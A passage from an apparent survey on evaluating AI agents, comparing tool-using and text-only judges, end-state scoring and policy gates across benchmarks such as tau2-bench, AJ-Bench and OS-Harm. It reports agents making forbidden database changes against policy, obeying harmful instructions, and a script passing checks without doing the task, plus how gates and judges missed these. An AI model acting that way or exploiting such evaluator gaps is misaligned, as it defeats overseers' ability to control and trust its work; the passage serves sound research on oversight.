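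They also reworded open-ended tasks. One task originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check those titles exactly, but they don't answer the original question, because a three-star review may contain the most useful criticism and a title may not mention the fault.

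A pipeline can avoid this loss by splitting the job into two subtasks. The first collects the reviews, and a program checks that none is missing. The second summarises the criticisms, and a model judge compares the summary with the reviews. The judge then has a smaller question to answer and the evidence in its prompt.

The agent also has to name the type of operation it performed and return a status. ServiceNow lists separate codes for a missing item, a lack of permission and invalid data, whereas the old benchmark accepted a general "N/A". A gate could use these codes to choose between retrying and asking a human for help. But the codes still come from the agent, so when it reports a missing item, the evaluator should confirm that the item is missing.

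### Replaying a run

An evaluator can sometimes reconstruct the state after the original environment is gone. It loads a copy of the starting database, repeats the worker's recorded changes and inspects the result. This works only if the record is complete and the tools behave the same way the second time. The evaluator has to use a copy because replaying a refund in a live system would pay the customer twice.

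Another form of replay uses recorded network traffic, the messages between the browser and the website. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* describes scoring runs this way without a live site. Developers can therefore correct a faulty check and rescore old runs. But the traffic includes only what the browser sent and what the server returned during the run. If the server accepted a change but failed to store it, the evaluator would have to query the database to find out.

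Many services have no copy of the database that an evaluator can reset, and building one takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that AppWorld took 14 months and about 60,000 lines of code for its engine alone. It proposes a substitute that takes less work, in which a model infers the final state from the conversation and tool results, and a judge compares this with the expected state. This method is a structured analysis of the record rather than a check of the actual state. If a tool reported a successful save but stored nothing, the inferred prices.csv would have three rows while the real one had two.

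### What a judge missed in 2,160 customer-service runs

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether a judge that reads the transcript gives the same verdicts as a comparison of the final database with a gold answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled 90 airline and retail requests from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database under a written policy. Each model handled each request three times without a gate and three times under each of three gate settings, for 2,160 runs in total.

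Im scored every run in four ways:

- End-state scoring replayed the run and compared the database and the required actions with the gold answer.
- A GPT-4.1 mini judge read the conversation and tool calls.
- The same judge also received the company's policy.
- A simple rule asked whether the task called for any change to the database and whether the agent had made one. It failed the run if the answers differed.

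The judge without the policy repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of the runs but agreed with end-state scoring on only 56.2%. A team that tested only its consistency would have rated it highly and missed this disagreement. Nearly all the disagreements came from the judge being more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that end-state scoring failed.

To find out which evaluators' verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing them. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, end-state scoring matched their labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly on 82% of runs, the simple rule on 77% and the judge on 58%.

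The sample included 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The table shows how the evaluators did on the labelled sample when the judges received the full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Wrong decisions about changes caught, of 53 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
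|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The judges missed the forbidden changes even though the transcripts contained the tool calls that made them. Querying the database might not have helped, because it would have shown a cancelled reservation, which is what the customer had asked for. To catch the error, the judges had to recognise that the agent should have refused the request.

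The simple rule took this answer from the benchmark, so it did not have to work it out. Its perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes was guaranteed, because a run counted as one of the 11 only if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the benchmark expected no change. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

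Operators of live services often don't know in advance whether a request should change the database. Im suggests that they could specify this for each type of request. That would work for requests to read out an order's status, which should never change the database. It would not be enough for cancellations, because the policy may allow them for some fares and forbid them for others.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped somewhat. Without the policy, it caught 34 of the 53 wrong decisions but passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it passed none of the forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect, so a gate built on it would send back most good work.

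People also found the policy hard to apply. The annotators' agreement on compliance had a kappa of only 0.31, even after they met to clarify the criteria. No evaluator matched the final labels better than one that called every run compliant. The study covers two kinds of customer service and judges from one company, so the exact rates may not carry over to other pipelines.

### Gates that read a shortened record

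Im also tested whether gates could stop forbidden changes before they happened. Without gates, the agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%). All but two of these were in the airline tasks, which include many requests that the agent should refuse.

In the gated runs, GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed change against the policy. The weakest setting only recorded GPT-4.1 mini's objections. The middle setting let the agent revise the change up to twice, then allowed it regardless. The strictest setting blocked the change if the revisions also failed. None of the settings significantly reduced forbidden changes. In retail runs by GPT-4.1, the strictest setting turned 17 outcomes from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, as judged by the simple rule, but this difference was not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

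Im traced two of the retail failures to the shortened record that the gate received. The software gave the gate only the last 20 messages, cut each one to 800 characters and kept only the last eight if the total exceeded 6,000 characters. In one run, the agent tried to modify an order, which the policy allowed only while the order was pending. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, so the gate never received it. The gate rejected the valid change five times and then blocked it. In the other run, the record no longer contained the step where the customer proved their identity, so the gate rejected a valid cancellation and return, and the agent gave up.

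Retail results were especially vulnerable because 59% exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of airline results. But Im did not fix the software and rerun the test, so the number of failures caused by the shortening is unknown. As with the lost tool calls that Xia and colleagues found, the designer should compare the evaluator's input with the original record. A gate with read access to the database could also have checked the order's status directly.

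### Letting a model choose what to open

A fixed program has to specify where to look, which is difficult when a worker builds a whole software project and decides how to organise the files. The evaluator that Zhuge and colleagues tested on DevAI in 2024 therefore searches the project for evidence about each requirement.

The evaluator's original design had eight modules. The team added them one at a time and measured how often its judgments of projects by the coding agent OpenHands matched the experts' consensus.

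| Module added | What it does | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the project meets the requirement | 65.0% |
| Graph | Maps the files and how they depend on one another | 76.0% |
| Read | Opens code, documents, images and other files | 82.2% |
| Locate | Finds the files that the requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | Looks for relevant pieces of code | 86.1% |
| Retrieve | Finds relevant passages in the record of the run | 90.2% |
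| Planning | Chooses the next action | 88.5% |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts | 88.0% |

The large gains came from finding and opening the right files. Search lowered agreement, so the team removed it before adding the next module. The projects' code was small enough to fit in a prompt, so search may help more with larger projects. Retrieval made almost no difference for OpenHands but helped with another agent, GPT-Pilot. Planning gave unstable results, though models have improved a great deal since 2024 and a current one might plan its inspection better. Memory seems to have let one wrong verdict influence the next, which is a reason to judge each requirement independently. The final version kept the first four modules and retrieval.

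The tools corrected one kind of error much more than the other. From the published agreement rates and the shares of requirements passed, one can estimate the error rates of both evaluators when neither had the record of the run:

| Agent under evaluation | Evaluator | Met requirements rejected | Unmet requirements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Plain judge | about 83% | about 7% |
| OpenHands | With modules | about 11% | about 8% |
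| GPT-Pilot | Plain judge | about 75% | about 2% |
| GPT-Pilot | With modules | about 9% | about 22% |

The plain judge rejected most of the work that met the requirements. With the modules, the evaluator accepted nearly all of that work, but it also accepted many more of GPT-Pilot's failures. Although overall agreement was much higher, accepting those failures would be a serious weakness if the evaluator were used as a gate.

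The experts are an imperfect standard too. Before they discussed their disagreements, each matched the eventual consensus on 76% to 93% of the requirements, depending on the expert and the coding agent. One of the three ran none of the code, and another saw no need to run it. The evaluator had no module for running code either. Since a program that looks right can still crash, the evaluator's agreement with the experts shows mainly that it could read a project as they did.

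### Writing a program to check an answer

Some questions need calculation rather than more evidence. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write and run short Python programs. Their system, TIR-Judge, alternates between reasoning and code:

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

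Here $x$ is the question and the answer or answers to judge, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. At step $k$, the judge $J$ writes reasoning $r_k$ and a program $c_k$. The interpreter $I$ runs the program and returns the output $o_k$. The text $s_k$ contains the earlier steps along with $r_k$, $c_k$ and $o_k$, and the judge reads it before continuing or giving its verdict.

In one example, the task is to write a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in one letter and 60 in the other, and found that the second was not all in capitals, so it chose the first. Qwen3-8B, a text-only judge, tried to count by reading and got 23 and 20. It chose the second letter, saying it had more Os, although it had counted fewer.

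A program can also test the wrong thing. The one in this example counted only capital Os, so it would have undercounted in the letter that contained some lowercase ones. This didn't affect the verdict, but it could have if the letter had been close to the limit.

TIR-Judge learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many judgments and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward is

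$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \land R_f = 1]\right)$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 if the code runs without errors and the judge uses at most three tool calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 only when both of these conditions hold. A correct judgment with clean code therefore earns 1, a correct judgment with broken code earns 0.1, and a wrong judgment earns nothing. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge meets the format condition only if it uses no tools. This teaches it not to write code where code is unlikely to help.

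One version of TIR-Judge is first trained on about 10,000 examples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second version is trained only on its own attempts. After a round of reinforcement learning, this second version generates several attempts at each question, and a correct one with working code is kept, with priority given to short attempts with few tool calls. Training on the kept attempts gives the next round a better starting point. The two versions performed about equally well on judging benchmarks.

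The training mattered more than the interpreter. When Xu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3 models the same tool, accuracy hardly improved and sometimes fell. Anyone adding a code tool to a small judge should therefore test whether the judge can use it.

TIR-Judge's interpreter also has no access to the worker's environment. It could count the rows in a copy of prices.csv included in the prompt, but it could not check whether the copy matched the file on disk.

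### Looking for harm in the record and in the environment

An evaluator may also need to know whether the worker caused harm along the way. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to the internal group its user named. The group includes an outside address, but the record looks routine, and the evaluator can discover the address only by looking up the group's members.

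Setia's team gave judges the same definition of harm but different evidence. One judge read the record of the run, another had read-only tools for inspecting the environment instead, and a third had both. The team also combined the first two judges' verdicts, counting a run as harmful if either judge found harm. The runs came from two sets of deliberately harmful tasks, one on files and one in a browser, and from OS-Harm, a set of 150 desktop runs with human labels.

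| Evidence | Harms found: files, of 44 | Browser, of 22 | OS-Harm, of 61 | False alarms: OS-Harm, of 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 30 | 5 | 41 | 6 |
| State only | 39 | 21 | 39 | 14 |
| Both, in one judge | 40 | 20 | 42 | 14 |
| Either of two separate judges | 41 | 21 | 47 | 15 |

Checking the state helped most in the browser, where the record of a click may not show what changed. On OS-Harm, judging from the record worked slightly better. "State" also meant something different there, because the tools read saved screens and original files rather than a live machine.

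The two separate judges found more harms together because they missed different ones. In several OS-Harm runs, the agent obeyed a harmful instruction but changed nothing in the final state, so the only evidence was in the record of the run. Inspecting the state also failed when an agent had deleted a file, because the judge couldn't tell that the file had ever existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown it. In another case, a keystroke logger had not yet had any effect when the judge checked, so the timing of the check also matters.

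On OS-Harm, a single judge given both kinds of evidence averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the judge given only the state. It apparently relied on the agent's account instead of continuing to investigate. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend two separate judges, at about 1.7 times the cost of the combined one. However, the results don't clearly show that making fewer tool calls hurt accuracy. The combined judge found slightly more harms than the state-only judge in two of the three sets, and two separate judges found only one more harm than the combined judge in each of the deliberately harmful sets.

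The study also shows how fixed programs can fail. The checks supplied with the file tasks found only 8 of the 44 harms. Many of them looked for a stolen file in one location, but Setia's team had deliberately changed the instructions so that the agent used another name, folder or encoding. On the eight tasks that kept the original route, the checks caught seven harms. A program that compared the whole folder before and after the run, like the last check on prices.csv, would also detect a file in an unexpected place.

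The judges also decided whether each OS-Harm task was complete, and seeing the state did not clearly improve their agreement with human labels. With a DeepSeek model, the judge that read only the record wrongly passed 3 of 101 incomplete tasks and wrongly failed 23 of 49 completed ones. The judge that saw only the state wrongly passed 10 of 98 and wrongly failed 15 of 49, while the judge that had both wrongly passed 1 of 101 and wrongly failed 19 of 49. With GPT-4.1, the record-only judge wrongly passed 16 of the 101 incomplete tasks, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the kind of evidence. The differences in overall accuracy between kinds of evidence were not statistically significant for either model.

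## How much tools improve verdicts

Tools did not clearly improve completion verdicts on the OS-Harm runs, but other studies report gains of more than ten points, and a few report losses. Comparisons are most useful when the model is the same with and without tools, because changing the model can affect verdicts as much as adding tools.

### The same judge with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing judges with and without tools. It has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs, covering web research, work on files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program replayed the worker's recorded actions to rebuild the final state. A judge with tools could then open the files, query the database or click through the document. For web research, it could load pages in a browser. A judge without tools saw only the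 task and the worker's record or answer.

In one task, the worker had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The record of its run lists clicks and drags with screen coordinates. The judge with tools selected the image in the rebuilt presentation and read its position from the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen. The image's left edge was at 930 and the middle of the slide at about 834, so the judge passed the run.

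Shi's team tested two models in both conditions: GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over three repeats, with success as the positive class.

| Kind of work | Recorded runs | GPT-5 mini: no tools → tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
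| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Mean of the seven scores | 516 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Both models improved on every kind of work, by about 13 points on average. But GPT-5 mini gained less than 2 points on databases and 31 on slides, so the average is a poor guide to the gain in any particular pipeline. The average also weights each kind of work equally, although office tasks make up only a fifth of the runs. Weighting by the number of runs lowers GPT-5 mini's average gain from 13.4 to about 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek's from 12.9 to about 13.7.

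Some of the individual gains are uncertain. For GPT-5 mini, the 95% confidence intervals with and without tools overlap on broad search, files and databases. For DeepSeek, they overlap on all three kinds of office work. These intervals come from repeating the same judgments three times, so they reflect the judge's randomness but not how the results might vary with different tasks.

F1 also makes a lenient judge look better than it is. An evaluator that passed every run would average about 67, estimated from the share of successful runs implied by the published error rates. Without tools, both models scored below that, as did the larger GPT-5, at 61.0.

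The error rates themselves say more about how these judges would work as gates. Averaged over the seven kinds of work, they were:

| Judge | False accepts: no tools → tools | False rejects: no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% → 26% | 42% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% → 34% | 33% → 15% |

Tools made both kinds of error less common, but DeepSeek's improvement came mostly from rejecting fewer successes. With tools, it still passed about a third of the failures. But on deep web search, its false accept rate rose from 21% to 36%, while its false reject rate fell from 49% to 17%. A team that adopted this judge for its 19-point F1 gain on deep web search would get fewer unnecessary retries but more bad results.

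The instructions probably contributed to this pattern. In the web tasks, both judges had to reject any claim they could not verify. Without a browser, a judge could verify claims only from memory, so it had to reject true claims that it could not confirm that way.

### More turns, more reasoning and more screenshots

Shi's team also varied DeepSeek's turn limit from 1 to 32 on files and the three kinds of office work. F1 rose with the limit, mostly over the first few turns. Extra turns helped most on slides and text documents, probably because the judge had to move around the document to find what it needed.

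More reasoning had a less consistent effect. GPT-5 mini's mean F1 rose from 72.4 at the low reasoning setting to 76.0 at medium, but was 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it.

Adding screenshots to the accessibility tree did not always help either. On spreadsheets, GPT-5 mini scored 81.9 with the tree alone, 82.9 with screenshots alone and 92.3 with both. On text documents, it scored 72.2 with the tree, 76.9 with screenshots and only 54.5 with both. There were only 24 text-document runs, so a few verdicts could change the score a lot, but Gemini 3 Flash showed the same drop. Shi and colleagues suggest that redundant material in the combined input can distract the judge.

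The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the scores. The team rebuilt its judge in ReAct, a format in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. GPT-5 mini then scored lower on all five kinds of work tested, and its 51.1 on broad web search was below the 60.8 it scored without tools. DeepSeek's score on slides, however, rose from 83.1 to 95.2. A result for "a judge with tools" therefore applies to a particular combination of model and software.

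### A better model instead of tools

In tests by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek scored 77.3 with tools and GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with tools, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them. They conclude that their tool-using judges consistently outperform the best judges without tools, but these results support that only for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes almost entirely from office work. Gemini was slightly ahead on broad search and databases, and 3 points ahead on files, although it could not open the files. For those three kinds of work, switching to a stronger model would have helped about as much as adding tools to a weaker one. The team did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so the results do not show how much they would have helped it.

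They did test four other models on broad search, files and slides:

| Judge | Broad search: no tools → tools | Files: no tools → tools | Slides: no tools → tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1 → 72.9 | 76.5 → 78.6 | 78.3 → 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 → 69.9 | 69.8 → 62.7 | 75.6 → 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.4 → 72.1 | 58.2 → 62.0 | 69.8 → 80.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.2 → 72.0 | 59.7 → 63.2 | 40.0 → 80.0 |

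Tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files, which lost 7 points. The models that did worst on slides without tools generally gained the most there.

### Apple's tests with search and code

A better prompt can also achieve some of what tools do. In work done at Apple, Findeis and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers and measured how often they chose the one labelled better (guessing would give 50%).

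Their system first prompts a model with questions about each answer, such as whether it contains code worth running. Depending on the replies, it uses a fact-checker based on web search, a code interpreter, or a version of the interpreter with instructions for checking maths. Another model call then uses the results to choose an answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools. This fallback is meant to prevent tools from making verdicts worse on questions they don't suit.

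The team compared the system with several ordinary judges, two of which used GPT-4o. One had a simple prompt asking only which answer was better. The other had a longer prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, with instructions to write its own answer first for comparison.

| Test | Judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
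| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, careful prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, careful prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, careful prompt | 88% | 93% |

For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers planted one to three errors in one answer from each pair. With the simple prompt, tools raised agreement by 18 points. But the careful prompt alone raised it by 15 points, and adding tools raised it by only 2 more. Testing only the simple prompt would therefore have greatly overstated the value of search.

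The two results with tools are close partly because the system rarely used the original prompts. It fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of the factual pairs, and the tool-using part had its own prompts. So the test does not show how a judge would perform with both the careful instructions and search results.

Each of the 310 programming pairs contained a correct reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, well below chance, apparently because they preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code corrected this, so the gain of 34 to 40 points partly reflects how much the style had misled the judges. A judge checking a single program might gain less.

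Tools were less useful on two other tests. On 116 grade-school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the tool-using judges reached only about 56%, and the careful prompt without tools did better than any of them. On easy programming problems, GPT-4-class judges scored above 97% without tools, and using the system lowered agreement by up to 9 points. Findeis's team suspects that the code-running pipeline added noise.

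On chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, the system mostly fell back to the ordinary judge as intended (73.9% of the time), and agreement dropped by at most about 2 points.

The team also gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the rest of the system, but this produced no notable gain on any of four datasets. With the careful prompt, the model often failed to return a verdict in the required format. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at using tools, but the result shows that tool access alone does not make a model a better judge.

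### Benchmarks of answer pairs

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for tools comes from the November 2026 version of the survey by You and colleagues. They compared five "agentic" judges, which use tools or carry out several separate checks, with three judges that other teams had trained to reason at length without tools. They used RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a judge recognises the better answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

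| Judge | How it checks | Underlying model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Writes and runs code | Qwen3 8B | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Adds correctness checks to a preference score | Llama 3 8B, with helper models | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Combines separate checks of different aspects | Qwen3 8B | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
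| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool to suit the reasoning | Qwen3 8B | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Calls several kinds of tool | Themis 7B | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | Reasons without tools | RRM 7B | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Reasons without tools | RM-R1 7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | Reasons without tools | Think-RM 7B | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, every agentic judge except TIR-Judge did worse than all three reasoning judges. But on RewardBench, the Agentic Reward Model also beat all three reasoning judges, and Multi-Agent Verification beat two of them.

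TIR-Judge may be stronger than the table suggests. You's team lists its JudgeBench score as 66.7, but Xu and colleagues, who developed TIR-Judge, report 72.0 in their main results for the version whose other two scores match those You's team lists. A score of 72.0 would put it ahead of every other judge in the table on JudgeBench.

The judges in the table differ in much more than tools. They use different underlying models, and the reasoning judges were trained specifically for this kind of comparison, whereas VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification ran on an ordinary Qwen3 8B. You et al. also took some scores from earlier papers and produced others themselves. The table shows that several published agentic designs do badly on these tests, but not how much of the difference is due to tools.

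Xu's team made a closer comparison by giving unmodified models a code interpreter. On the same three tests, the interpreter lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.8 to 3.3. Without tools, Qwen3 8B scored 67.5 on JudgeBench, or 64.9 when it rated each answer separately. Both scores are about 20 points higher than those of the two agentic judges built on the same model, though the test set-ups may have differed.

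The interpreter was more useful on another benchmark, PPE Correctness, where Gemini's average rose from 74.8 to 78.0. The largest gain, from 75.0 to 84.0, was on writing tasks with instructions that a program can check. When Gemini rated answers separately, which is closer to a completion check, its accuracy on these tasks rose from 63.9 to 73.5, but it fell from 53.3 to 47.9 on CodeJudgeBench, a test of judging programs, where one would expect an interpreter to help.

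The team also trained two versions of its own judge on the same data, one with code execution and one without. The version with code execution did better on reasoning and following instructions, while the text-only version did slightly better on chat and safety. The shared training data makes this a cleaner test than comparing judges from different papers.

### When the evidence is outside the prompt

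You et al. argue that a judge needs tools when the material it receives lacks the evidence for a verdict. Benchmarks with fixed answer pairs seldom create that need, since a judge can often decide by working through the problem. They therefore reward good reasoning and only partly test how well a judge searches for evidence.

One can state this explanation more exactly. Let $Y$ be whether the subtask is really complete, and let $O$ be what a tool returns. As before, $x$ is the work and $C$ is the context supplied with it. The information that the tool adds is

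$$I(Y; O \mid x, C) = H(Y \mid x, C) - H(Y \mid x, C, O)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. In the grinder example, opening prices.csv adds information because the worker's reply is the same whether or not the file exists.

Tools can also help when all the evidence is in the prompt but the model cannot reliably work out what it implies. For example, a piece of text determines how many times the letter O appears in it, but language models often miscount, so TIR-Judge did better by counting with a program. Similarly, the result of a self-contained program follows from its code and input, but a judge that works it out by reading is likely to make a mistake.

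With that addition, the explanation fits many of the results. GPT-5 mini's largest gains in AJ-Bench were on office tasks, where a judge can tell little about the final document from a list of clicks. Gains were small on database tasks, where the commands make the outcome much clearer. The questions in Apple's factual test covered subjects such as the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. GPT-4o had probably learned many of the facts in training. The careful prompt got it to use them, but no prompt could have made it recall a price that changed that morning.

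This also helps explain the maths results. A judge that has misunderstood a problem will write a program for the wrong calculation, even if the program does the arithmetic correctly. Findeis's team had chosen the 116 problems because GPT-4o got them wrong, so a GPT-4o judge was likely to repeat the misunderstanding.

The slides fit less well. Without tools, F1 on the same 42 runs ranged from 40.0 for GLM-4.7 to 78.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. A judge that passed every run would score 67, and no judge could do much better if the records contained no useful evidence. Three models scored above 75, so the records must have contained considerable evidence that weaker models failed to use. Tools may have helped the weaker models mainly by making the result easier to see.

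Gemini's loss on CodeJudgeBench doesn't fit the explanation at all, unless the model wrote poor tests or misread their results. Even where the explanation predicts that tools could help, a judge has to use them well.

### What else could explain the gains

The two conditions in AJ-Bench differed in their instructions as well as their tools. For office tasks, the judge without tools received five short guidelines, while the judge with tools received several pages of advice. That advice included an instruction to accept a run that reached the goal by a different method from the one the task named. This instruction could reduce false rejects even if the judge never opened the document.

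The errors on slides are consistent with this. GPT-5 mini's false reject rate fell from 67% to 29%, while its false accept rate rose slightly, from 14% to 16%. DeepSeek's false reject rate fell from 54% to 21%, and its false accept rate stayed at 11%. The advice may not explain the whole change, because seeing the finished slide would also help a judge recognise a success. But in Apple's factual test a prompt alone added 15 points, and Shi's team did not try the longer advice without tools.

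Tool-using judges also do more computation. They can take many turns, each with another model call, while a judge without tools normally gives its verdict in one. Extra calls can improve a verdict without any new evidence, as they did for the Universal Verifier. A fairer baseline would let the text-only judge reread the record over a similar number of calls. Shi and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for judges with tools, so their results do not separate the effect of tools from the effect of extra computation.

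The team chose tasks that made the benchmark's environments more predictable than those in a live pipeline. It removed office tasks with unstable screens so that repeating the same actions would always produce the same final state. It also left out shopping and travel searches because prices change too quickly for a repeatable test. The benchmark therefore has no subtasks like checking the grinder's price, where a text-only judge would be at its greatest disadvantage. The average gain could underestimate how much tools help with such subtasks.

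The labels for broad searches are also less reliable than the others, because they came from a majority vote of six models, including GPT-5. People checked the labels for the file, database and office tasks, and labelled the deep searches by hand. If a judge made the same mistakes as the six models, those mistakes would be marked as correct. Broad searches account for only 27 of the 516 runs, but their score is one of the seven in the average.

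### Whether newer models still need tools

The models in AJ-Bench date from 2025 and early 2026, and those in Apple's study are older. Current models reason better and know more, so they should need less help with arithmetic, familiar facts and short programs. They are also better at using tools, which could increase the gains where evidence is missing. The comparisons on older models can't show which effect is larger.

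Tests of more recent models have mostly looked at text-only judging. *Lean4Agent* (2026) had GPT-5.5 assess written plans for agents' jobs. For plans to understand a research paper, its verdicts largely agreed with those of a formal verification system, which checks a plan by logical rules. For software tasks, where success depends on what happens when the code runs, its verdicts agreed only weakly with the formal checks and with how well the plans worked in practice. It often missed information that passed between steps if the description didn't mention it. The test did not include a version of GPT-5.5 that could run the code.

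Mohammadi also tested only judges without tools, as did Verma and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.4. Their results support the idea that missing evidence limits a judge, but they don't measure how much tools would improve its verdicts.

A test on current models could separate these effects by running the same model and rubric under three conditions. In the grinder subtask, one judge would see only the worker's reply, a second would also get the contents of prices.csv in its prompt, and a third would have to open the file itself. Comparing the first two would show how much the evidence helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the judge can find that evidence without help.

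## How tool-using evaluators fail

An evaluator that opens prices.csv can still return the wrong verdict. It has to choose what to check, use a suitable tool, read the result correctly and decide when it has seen enough. You et al. note that the verdict may look well supported even after a mistake at one of these steps, because the record contains real tool calls and results.

### Errors in the checking loop

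Shi and colleagues sorted the errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 made on AJ-Bench when it had tools:

| Kind of work | Needed tool not used | Wrong tool used | Result misread | Wrong conclusion from correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep web search | 4% | 2% | 40% | 54% |
| Broad web search | 12% | about 0% | 57% | 31% |
| Files | 5% | 2% | 56% | 37% |
| Postgres databases | 6% | 3% | 48% | 42% |
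| Spreadsheets | 20% | about 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Text documents | about 0% | about 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Slides | 22% | about 0% | 67% | 11% |

Most errors came after the judge had called a suitable tool. The percentages for office work appear to rest on ten or fewer errors per row, so small differences there mean little.

The categories are also loose. Shi's team illustrates a missing tool call with a run in which the judge reached the right conclusion. The worker had to find a maths paper and rename it answer.html, but it read 51 files and renamed none. The judge searched for answer.html, didn't find it and wrote that the worker had not created it. The software still recorded a pass. The team suspects that the judge hit its output limit before stating a final verdict, or that the software mistook an earlier remark for the verdict. A pipeline can avoid this by treating an unfinished verdict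 as undecided.

In another run, the judge checked the wrong part of the code. The worker had to fix a bug in a computer-vision program, where one layer expected 256 input channels instead of 512, but the worker changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and traced the data affected by that edit, but never examined the faulty layer. Running the program would probably have exposed the mismatch.

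Fixed programs can also check the wrong thing. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task that required a script to copy a disk image. The worker's script only gave the existing file a second name. The checks passed because the new name existed and its contents matched the original, but they didn't test whether the two names referred to separate files. There seems to be no published rate for this kind of error. As one precaution, the evaluator can write down, before each check, which result would make the subtask fail.

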